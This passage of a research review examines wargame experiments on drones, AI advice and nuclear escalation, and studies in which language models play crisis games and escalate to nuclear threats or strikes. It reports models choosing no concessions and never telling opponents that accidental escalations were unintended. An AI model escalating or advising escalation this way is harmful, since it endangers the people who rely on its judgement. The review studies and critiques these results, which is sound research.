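*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) got a much clearer result from seven small games. It assigned 28 people with military experience to teams, each playing a planning cell at a US air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional hostile state of Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to propose a response in its own words, while note-takers recorded the discussion.

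All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that had lost a crew. Players joked about the drone and called it "mostly disposable", but they also worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks. Those who lost a crew talked more about degrading Katunia's air defences, and two of the three teams planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

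The crewed aircraft in the game carried people who died, so the game can't separate the effect of having people aboard from the effect of their deaths. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey experiment with 158 US military officers. The officers favoured stronger retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued or captured.

These results are evidence against the view that uncrewed weapons always make crises more dangerous, but they do not settle the overall effect. In another of his games, players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they thought retaliation was unlikely. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a later talk, reports his view that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, making conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. The games also involve remotely piloted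 aircraft and an attacker known to everyone, so they do not test autonomy or misattribution.

As far as their articles show, none of these researchers pre-registered their games. Lin-Greenberg sets out what each hypothesis predicts about the players' decisions and discussions, and Schneider and colleagues do something similar, but readers have no dated record that the predictions came first. A small discrepancy between Lin-Greenberg's two accounts shows why this matters. In 2019 he wrote that no team that lost a drone took steps to recover the wreckage, but in 2022 he reported that one such team had recommended recovering or destroying it "if easy". Both are defensible readings of a conditional plan, and the main conclusion holds either way. With only seven games, however, one borderline decision changes a result from 0% to 25% of a group. A pre-registered coding rule would have settled how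 to count it.

### Adding AI advice to a nuclear crisis

The over-reliance claim concerns advice, which none of these games varied. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach (2025) proposes experimental games in which only some teams have an AI decision-support system. He thinks fully autonomous weapons deserve less attention than subtle changes, such as how an AI system might affect which information reaches leaders, how confident they are in a prediction or how much time they believe they have. He argues that because experimental games are simpler than military exercises such as the Pentagon's Proud Prophet of 1983, researchers could run dozens or even hundreds more of them.

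Such a game would also need a group that receives the same recommendation from a human analyst, which Tao's experiment lacked. It would need several moves, so that the adviser can give correct advice before it makes a mistake. A single visible error made Tao's participants cautious, and a team might stay cautious longer because a member who remembers the error can remind the others.

No results from such a game seem to have appeared since. The nearest precedent is a set of 2023 games in which CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI. CSIS concluded that ignorance about the rival's algorithms made escalation more likely only once the two states were already fighting below the nuclear threshold. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which defence attachés from NATO countries played an Arctic crisis against an AI-run Russia.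 The organisers tested whether an off-the-shelf AI system could imitate an adversary credibly, and explicitly did not evaluate NATO's decisions. The game could help designers who need a cheap opponent, but it provides no evidence on whether AI advice makes people escalate.

A project funded by the European Union could supply a platform for Rautenbach's idea. Wargames as Experiments: Strategy and Unintended Escalation (WESUE), hosted by the University of Southern Denmark, set out to study how nuclear restraint might fail. According to its description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the project planned a simplified software game that people can play repeatedly, with randomised treatments to isolate causes. The project's coordinator, Jean-François Bélanger, began with paper games about escalation in Europe and then developed digital versions, according to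 CORDIS's *Could war-gaming help turn back the hands of the doomsday clock?* (2026). The design is suited to testing claims about AI, but the project description does not list AI among the things to vary. Adding an adviser labelled either "AI" or "staff analyst" would be a small change to such software.

### A test of the misattribution claim

A game can also test part of the misattribution claim, as in this invented design. Four players form the cabinet of state A, and four others form the cabinet of its nuclear-armed rival, state B. The researchers play a third state, C, from a script, and neither team knows that C is involved. During a naval stand-off between A and B, C tries to start a war between them by sinking one of A's supply ships with a torpedo, killing twelve sailors.

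The researchers vary two things at random. The torpedo comes from either a crewed submarine or an autonomous one, and A learns which. A then receives a report on who was responsible, written either by human analysts or by an AI system. In every game the report cites the same evidence and gives a 70% chance that B was responsible. The two cabinets can exchange messages, so B can deny the attack and A has to decide whether to believe it. Over three further moves, both cabinets choose from a ranked list of actions that runs from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons.

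Before the sinking, someone cuts one of A's undersea cables. The same source correctly blames B, and A soon receives proof. This gives A a reason to trust the source, and it lets the researchers see whether teams also reject correct advice.

The number of deaths has to be the same in every game because Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that casualties strongly affect retaliation. Keeping the evidence the same is more debatable, because a real uncrewed submarine has no crew to capture or identify and so might leave less evidence. That could make a wrong attribution more likely, but naval engineers and intelligence analysts are better placed to judge whether it would. The game tests whether leaders respond differently to the same evidence when the attacker is uncrewed.

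The primary outcome is whether A orders an armed attack on B's forces or territory after the sinking and before the game ends, which can be recorded without interpretation. A secondary outcome is the chance each of A's players gives, privately and before the team discusses it, that B was responsible. This would show whether a difference in retaliation came from a difference in belief. Nuclear use is only a secondary outcome because it will probably be too rare to analyse reliably.

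The registered prediction is that A attacks B about 20 percentage points more often when the submarine is uncrewed. With 93 games for each type of submarine, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 points either side of the observed difference. A rise of more than 14 points would therefore be statistically significant support for the claim. A rise of less than six points, or a fall, would count against it, because the interval would exclude a 20-point effect. A rise of between six and 14 points would leave the question open. If the type of submarine made no difference, the study would count against the claim about four times in five.

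Researchers could apply the same rule to the two sources of advice. If A attacked no more often after the AI report than after the human one, that would be evidence against the idea that people give a machine's attribution more weight than a human's in a crisis.

### How many games

The figure of 93 comes from a standard formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates of escalation in the two conditions and p̄ their average. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of games needed in each condition is

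n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 50% and 30%, the numerator is about 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, which gives 93 games in each condition. Rare outcomes need far more games because the differences in their rates between conditions are small. Detecting a rise in nuclear use from 5% to 10% takes about 435 games in each condition.

The same games can test two factors. Half of the games with an uncrewed submarine have an AI report and half have a human one, so 186 games are enough to compare both the submarines and the advisers. Finding out whether the two factors reinforce each other takes many more games, because it means comparing one difference with another.

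| What the study should detect | Games in total | Players, at eight per game |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack in 50% of games against 30%, for submarine type or adviser | 186 | About 1,500 |
| The same gap between any two of the four combinations | 372 | About 3,000 |
| An effect of AI advice that is 20 points larger when the submarine is uncrewed | About 750 | About 6,000 |
| Nuclear use in 10% of games against 5% | 870 | About 7,000 |

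Sample size should be counted in games rather than players, because each team makes one decision and its members influence one another before making it. Lin-Greenberg therefore treats each game as a single observation. If he had counted his 28 players separately, with 13 in the crewed condition and 15 in the drone condition, the probability of getting his result by chance would have appeared to fall from 1 in 35 to 1 in 37 million, even though the number of decisions was the same.

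Individual survey answers contain more information than one answer per team, but less than answers from the same number of independent people. If each team has m members and their answers have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the number of players divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five members per team and a correlation of 0.3, 580 players provide about as much information as 264 independent people. In a game between two cabinets, the teams also react to each other, so all eight players together provide one observation of whether the crisis escalated.

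### The case against small games

Most games fall well short of these numbers. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed did not adequately quantify statistical significance, account for errors and biases, or include enough control games. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and know the field, but they do not list the games they reviewed, which makes the claim hard to check. This criticism fits the US–China game's comparisons of accuracy and training, but it fits Lin-Greenberg's experiment less well, because he had a control condition and an effect large enough for seven games to suggest it. League and Dawson acknowledge that limited resources are the main cause, and think that even a generously funded programme could not control for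 every relevant difference between human players.

They also argue that games strongly bias players towards action. People who have set aside an afternoon to play want to do something, while a real government can wait, ask for more information or let the matter drop. The bias is plausible but limited. In Schneider and colleagues' game, no team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario and only 9% did in the second, in which the enemy had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Most teams wanted to restore the status quo.

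If the bias is equally strong in every condition, it mostly cancels out when researchers compare conditions, but it can still hide an effect if nearly everyone acts. In the second scenario, 81% of teams put nuclear forces on alert, which left little room for any treatment to raise the figure. The bias does not cancel out when only one group has something new to try, such as a cyber weapon or an AI adviser. It would help to give the other teams something equally interesting that has no bearing on escalation, and to make "wait for more information" an option that produces new information in the next move.

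Defenders of small games reply that the discussions are valuable in themselves. Lin-Greenberg compares his method to historical case studies, in which a researcher learns from the reasons people give, and he used the larger survey to check the result. This is a good argument for using games to discover mechanisms. A transcript can show that an officer connected retaliation with the death of the crew, but not how often officers in general would do so.

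The other common defence of wargames is their realism. Rautenbach argues that players behave more like real decision-makers than survey respondents do, because they are immersed in a contest where their choices have consequences. The best available figures measure attention. When Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with an identical survey, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73% of survey respondents. Players evidently took in the details better, which makes their decisions more informative, but someone can follow an imaginary crisis closely without feeling the fear a real one would cause.

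One-sided games, in which a team responds to a script, lose some of this realism because no opponent can surprise the players. All three research teams accepted this limitation to keep the games comparable. Many of the players' plans included responses to particular reactions by Other State, which Schneider and colleagues found somewhat reassuring. The loss of realism would be greater in games about misattribution, because a rival's denial may be what stops the escalation.

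### Finding enough players

The main difficulty in running these games is persuading enough busy people to give up several hours at the same time. Schneider and colleagues did not pay their players, but they offered refreshments and often attached a game to a conference or course that people were already attending. Even with help from the Naval War College and several universities, they needed about two years to assemble 115 teams. At that rate, assembling the 372 teams needed for the misattribution game's 186 plays would take more than six years. Secrecy is a minor obstacle because invented countries allow officials to take part without revealing real plans, although 59% of Schneider and colleagues' players said they had thought of a particular real country.

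Recruitment is harder still when players need expertise. Only 16% of the 580 players said they had nuclear expertise, so a study limited to them would have had fewer than a hundred players. Lin-Greenberg points out that researchers have obtained larger samples from students and online players, but usually without experts arguing face to face. *Evidence of the unthinkable* reports on one large project, the SIGNAL platform, which compared games with and without specialised nuclear weapons and ran a survey experiment alongside them. Online players don't have to travel, but the organisers still have to recruit many of them and keep them until the end.

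Replacing B's cabinet with a script that always denies the attack would cut the misattribution game from about 1,500 players to about 750. Sending the same denial at the same point in every game would also reduce random variation, but the scripted version would not show how a real cabinet in B would respond to a false accusation. A sensible compromise is to run the scripted version with students and junior officials first, and then a few dozen two-sided games with experts. Several universities and staff colleges could share the work by running the same registered game in their existing courses, provided that each includes every condition.

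## Crisis games played by AI models

A language model is software that produces text after training on an enormous body of writing. Researchers can run hundreds of crisis games with language models in the time it takes to gather one team of officers. They describe a crisis to the model, tell it which state it leads and ask for a move. Another program then works out the consequences, updates the description and prompts the model for its next move.

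These games test only what a model chooses or recommends, which is the first step in the claim that AI advice raises the risk of nuclear escalation. They can't show how a president or cabinet would decide in the same crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games between eight invented nations, all played by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, in three starting scenarios: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. The models tended to start arms races but rarely launched nuclear strikes.

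The prompts gave each nation a history and goals, and some nations wanted to overturn the existing order. Rivera and colleagues warned that these details probably affected the results. They thought the findings might still be informative because they expected real military users to give models goals and historical context too. Researchers disagree about how much of the escalation those details explain.

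### Payne's tournament

The games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) involved two nuclear powers instead of eight nations. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while State Beta had a much larger army and a leader described in the prompts as unpredictable. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

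Each turn had three stages. In the reflection stage, the model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting. It then forecast the opponent's next move. In the decision stage, it announced an intention and chose an action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The program fed the text of each stage into the next, so the model wrote its assessment before making its choice. This order rules out reasons invented entirely after the decision, but it doesn't prove that the reasons caused the decision.

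The menu described 30 actions in words. Each had a score that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that the action was accidental.

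| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides played (a game against itself counts as two) | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Reached 450 or more ("tactical use") | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Reached 850 or more (threat against cities) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Reached 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) | 0 | 1 | 2, both through accidents |

The study's best-known figure, 95%, has circulated with two meanings. The title of a King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses it for nuclear signalling, while a comment from Payne in the same release uses it for tactical nuclear use. His paper contains both figures, and each is 20 of the 21 games. In 20 games both sides made a nuclear signal, meaning a move that scored at least 125, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. At least one side reached 450, the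 threshold for tactical nuclear use, in 20 games. Payne also writes that tactical use was less common than signalling. That is true of the individual models, which each reached 450 in 9 to 12 of their 14 games, but the game totals are equal because only one side has to reach 450 for a game to count.

"Tactical use" is too broad a label for everything above 450. A move at 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, but moves at 850 and 950 are threats of a strategic attack, so a side that only made threats would count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne reports that three times a side made such a threat although the game's nuclear threshold had not been crossed. If those were three separate games and no strike followed, the number of games with actual nuclear use falls from 20 to 17, or 81%. An accident could also turn a lesser threat into a strike. Payne has published his game records,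 so anyone can recount. Until someone does, the 95% figure is accurate for nuclear signalling by both sides but is only an upper limit for nuclear use.

Even 81% is very high, and other results support the same conclusion. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu. The most accommodating move they made, a return to pre-crisis positions, accounted for about 7% of moves. After the 46 accidents, no model told its opponent that the move had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. However, only one of the three strategic nuclear wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a set of tactical strikes, respectively, before accidents raised both to the maximum.

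GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. Against other models, it reached 450 in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided split about once in 55 times. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure but acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios. The scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In the first-strike scenario, the prompt included the statement that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", so a model that then prepares a nuclear strike is following its briefing.

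The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side with the more escalatory move generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the moves, and a lead of five points won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides launched everything in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. According to the website Uncrowned Armory, Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation questioned whether outcomes that involve strategic nuclear use should count as wins. His objection is a good one. These rules also make the absence of concessions less surprising than Payne finds it, because a concession tended to lose territory and brought no benefit in return.

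### A benchmark of single decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses separate multiple-choice questions instead of a game. CSIS and the company Scale AI built it around 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and three other topics have 25 each: arms control, preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to acquire them. In the escalation scenarios, a model chooses between no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

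The researchers put each question to eight models five times, with different states in the decision-maker's role, and collected about 380,000 answers. They shuffled the options to stop a preference for, say, the first answer from distorting the results. The benchmark measures how often a model picks each option, with every scenario counting equally, and how well its five answers to the same prompt agree. It does not grade accuracy because these questions have no agreed right answers.

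The models chose a nuclear option in about 8% to 23% of escalation answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude never chose it. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked only once could get either.

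Changing which state the decision-maker represented had a large effect. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of written explanations, a quarter of those for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that stressed an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by at most eight percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models.

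Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) presents the same main results and warns that they shouldn't be treated as a ranking of models and that the benchmark can't show why the models differ.

The benchmark found nuclear use in less than 2% of single answers, while Payne found it in more than 80% of whole games, which averaged about 31 moves between the two sides. This difference in counting explains part of the gap. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or 47%. Something else has to explain the rest, such as the way moves provoke countermoves, the rules, or differences between the models in the two studies.

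### Training texts, fine-tuning or the game

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the escalation to the texts used in training. The classics of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, while little has been written about ending a nuclear war early or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, so those doubts never reach the training data. A model that learned from public statements would therefore overestimate what leaders are prepared to do.

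Panda and Reddie also call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, so a game without humans provides data only about models. They are right about human crises. Payne presents his results partly as support for theories by Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, but models that learned from their work would probably reason in their terms even if the theories were false. League and Dawson accept that such games reveal little about how people would fight, but they argue that machine decisions deserve study in their own right because people and AI will probably make future decisions together.

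Payne's own explanation concerns a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kinds they prefer. He suggests that this training gave GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint that a deadline could overcome. Panda and Reddie wrongly describe his hypothesis as being that the training makes models more inclined to escalate. One result from the earlier games fits Payne's view: GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five models without this training, escalated more than the others.

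League and Dawson suspect that the design of these games leads models to escalate. Their models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, each side set its own goals, and the crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis again ended without war, this time with no demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

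They ran each version only a few times, which they acknowledge is too few to establish anything. But the change fits other evidence that instructions affect how models play. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, ten times for each setting. When they told the model to write down de-escalation strategies before moving, the average escalation score fell by 57%, and the number of nuclear actions fell from about six to none. Reducing the randomness of the model's word choice cut the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations still achieved their aims.

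Neither training nor game structure alone seems to explain the models' behavior. Training texts do not change between scenarios, so they can't by themselves explain why GPT-5.2 was restrained in one set of games and aggressive in another. Game structure can't explain why Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under the same rules. An experiment can measure how much each contributes.

### A two-by-two experiment

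League and Dawson propose a test that would use a single scenario and a single fixed version of one model. It would vary the two features that distinguished their games from Payne's: whether players write their moves freely or choose from a menu, and whether they set their own goals or receive one. The explanations predict different patterns of escalation across the four combinations.

| If the cause is | Free moves, own goals | Free moves, assigned goal | Menu, own goals | Menu, assigned goal |
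|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | High | High | High | High |
| The assigned goal | Low | High | Low | High |
| The menu | Low | Low | High | High |
| Goal and menu in combination | Low | Low | Low | High |

League and Dawson's runs belong in the two columns with free moves. They saw low escalation in the first and high escalation in the second. If that result holds up, it favours the assigned goal as the explanation. Payne's games belong roughly in the last column, where every explanation predicts high escalation, so his results can't be used to choose between them. His prompts did not always state a goal, but they made clear what each side stood to lose.

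A few hundred games would be enough to detect large effects. With 400 games, 100 for each combination of goal or no goal and menu or no menu, researchers could compare 200 games with an assigned goal against 200 without one. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points. The same 400 games could reliably show that the goal matters more with a menu only if its effect were about 28 points larger with a menu than without one.

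"Resolve the dispute on your terms" is an aggressive goal, so a rise in escalation could come from having any assigned goal or from this goal being aggressive. Some games should also assign a peaceful goal, such as keeping the present border without a war. The outcome needs a narrower definition than Payne's, for instance whether either side deliberately fires a nuclear weapon at the other. People who don't know which version of the game they are reading should classify the free-form moves.

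Even a clear result would not settle the whole dispute. If escalation were high in all four combinations, the cause could be the training texts, the human feedback or something else in how the developer built the model. If escalation rose only when the model was assigned the goal, Panda and Reddie could still argue that the model learned from strategic writing that winning a dispute means threatening people. Testing their explanation directly requires changing the training texts, for example by training one copy of a model further on accounts of crises that ended peacefully and comparing it with an unaltered copy.

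Changing the language of the prompt is an easier but less precise test, because it draws on a different part of the training texts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in a particular language can strengthen restraint, using Japanese as its example. Jensen and colleagues, who used only English, note that a model's choices can change with the language.

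### Why a thousand runs can still mislead

League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise figure that is still too high. Similarly, if a model uses nuclear weapons in 60% of 1,000 games, the 95% confidence interval extends about three percentage points either side. That interval applies to this version of the model with this prompt, and doesn't measure how far 60% is from the rate at which another model, or a human government, would use nuclear weapons.

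To generalise to language models as a group, researchers have to sample several models. Suppose they test M models and run each R times. The variance of their estimate of the average escalation rate is

τ²/M + σ²/(MR)

where τ is the spread between models and σ the spread between runs of the same model. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Take an average rate of 15%, with a spread between models of five points. A thousand runs of one model leave a standard error of about 5.1 points, almost all of it from the choice of model. The same thousand runs divided among eight models reduce it to about 2.1.

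Testing more models doesn't remove a bias they all share, and they probably share many, because their developers train them on much of the same writing. Finding a shared bias requires comparing the models with something else, and League and Dawson suggest mathematically optimal play, historical crises and human players. Lamparth and colleagues' game with 107 people provides one comparison with human players. The drawback of historical crises is that models may remember the outcome. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the map. League and Dawson want a separate study that starts from the historical record and changes it step by step, to find how much must change before a model stops repeating it.

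### From playing a leader to advising one

A model that plays a president must move every turn and has in effect been told what counts as winning. An official who consults a model is more likely to ask for three options and their risks, or for a summary of what the other side may be thinking. The model can then attach conditions, ask for more information or recommend waiting. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers to a small sample of questions, and the models did so in 19% of escalation answers. They usually proposed combinations or conditional versions of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

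Claude's results suggest how much the format could matter. Claude Sonnet 4 reached Payne's "tactical use" band 12 times out of 14, but Claude never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Researchers could test the effect of format by taking positions from Payne's published games and giving each to the same model twice, once telling it to act as the leader and once asking it to advise the leader. If the advice were much milder than the move, results from games would exaggerate the risk from decision-support systems. The advice could still be dangerous if it were wrong in a subtler way, such as overstating how likely the enemy is to strike.

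### Open tests and closed systems

Almost anyone can do this research. Rivera and colleagues have published their code, and so has Payne. Jensen and colleagues are releasing their scenarios and answers. A few hundred games against one model take hours, and nobody needs a security clearance or a politician's time. Because the games are so easy to rerun, a researcher may be tempted to rewrite a prompt twenty times and report only the version that ended in nuclear war. Pre-registration would take almost no effort and matters more here than in a game that takes two years to run.

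The results go out of date as models change. Payne expected newer versions to replace the three models he used shortly, and they have. Developers may also update a model on their own servers in the middle of a study. League and Dawson therefore want copies that researchers can store and run locally, though that excludes the most advanced models, which may be the ones officials use. The best way to keep the findings current is to run the same scenarios on every major release and track how behaviour changes.

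Secrecy is harder to overcome. Uncrowned Armory reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform brings commercial models into military work. But a military system may add its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up this way may behave differently from the versions they tested. League and Dawson think that the work needs access to classified information and senior leaders, and that few institutions have everything it requires. A defence ministry could run the published scenarios on its own system without revealing how the system works, but outsiders could not verify the results.

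## Repeating studies with officers, officials and other countries

Claims about AI and escalation usually cover all nine states with nuclear weapons, but most of the experiments described so far took place in Britain or the United States. Only testing can show whether a Pakistani officer reading about an Indian threat responds as a British MP does to a Russian one.

In an exact replication, researchers repeat a procedure with new people from the same population to find out whether the first result was a fluke. Flukes are common. If a result only just reached statistical significance and the true effect equals the estimate, a repetition with the same sample size has only an even chance of reaching significance again.

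Repeating a study's procedure with people who differ in a known way, such as officers instead of students, tests how widely its result applies. If the effect does not appear, it may be absent in the new group, or the original finding may have been wrong. Researchers can tell these apart by also repeating the study in the original population at the same time, but they rarely do. For example, British MPs, unlike citizens, did not find automated nuclear threats more credible than ordinary ones, but the two studies differed in design and date as well as population.

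### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest test of automation bias in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In 2022 they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, five with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and four without (Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden). The Russian and Chinese samples represented only urban adults.

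Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right. Unlike Tao's North Korea experiment, this design includes the same advice from a human and mixes good advice with bad.

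People changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing.

Participants' responses to AI advice also depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. However, these estimates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI rather than error. The estimate for the top of the index is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

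The task was hard enough that some reliance on advice made sense. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, but a trained operator has knowledge to check it against.

The article doesn't report rates of automation bias by country. Its statistical models let the rate at which people change their answers vary by country, but they estimate a single effect of AI knowledge for all nine, and so assume that this effect is the same in Russia as in the United States. Reanalysing the existing data by country would cost almost nothing and should come before any new survey.

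### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It counts errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves.

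The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

They also changed their answers about as often after human advice (6.1%) as after AI advice (6.5%), so whatever misled some cadets was apparently not specific to AI. The adviser's described quality mattered more. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing.

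Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task could also explain it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who have worked out the answer have good reason to resist bad advice. The adjustment for practice scores only partly accounts for skill, because five rounds are a crude measure of it. Nationality could also contribute, since the study compared American cadets with young people from nine countries.

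The rates of algorithm aversion were almost identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but this finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. Someone whose initial answer was correct and matched the AI's advice therefore seems to have counted as rejecting correct advice.

The totals support this reading. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of them, or roughly 258. Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those, almost nine in ten, as rejections of correct advice, although the cadets had got most of the practice rounds right unaided. Many of these cadets must have agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would include only rounds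 in which correct advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. Until someone calculates it, the study can't show whether cadets reject good advice as often as the public does, or whether aversion is more common than bias.

Cadets also have far less experience than nuclear commanders. These cadets were 22 or 23 years old on average and volunteered through an introductory course for a few bonus points. Commanders have habits, good and bad, that they developed over decades and that cadets have not yet formed.

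Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart, and language models became everyday tools in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that matching pictures of aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. They are right about the matching, but people's trust in an adviser called an "AI algorithm" could well have changed.

The task had no nuclear content, and participants faced no consequences for mistakes. It also tested only whether they followed bad advice, not whether they would notice an attack that the machine had missed.

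### What officers trust

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, also found little sign of automation bias. The researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system for military targeting and used it in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

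Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so this study adds a sixth nuclear-armed state to the evidence. The paper calls the result algorithm aversion. People's willingness to approve a strike shows which advice they trust more, but not whether the advice they distrust is right. Extra detail could also be dangerous, because an explanation that makes people trust good advice might make bad advice more convincing too.

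The findings seem to conflict with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Perhaps people take more care when researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that operators used the system according to how much certainty their commanders had decided to require. If so, an experiment on individuals would miss the main danger, which is that an organisation orders its staff to trust a machine too much. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

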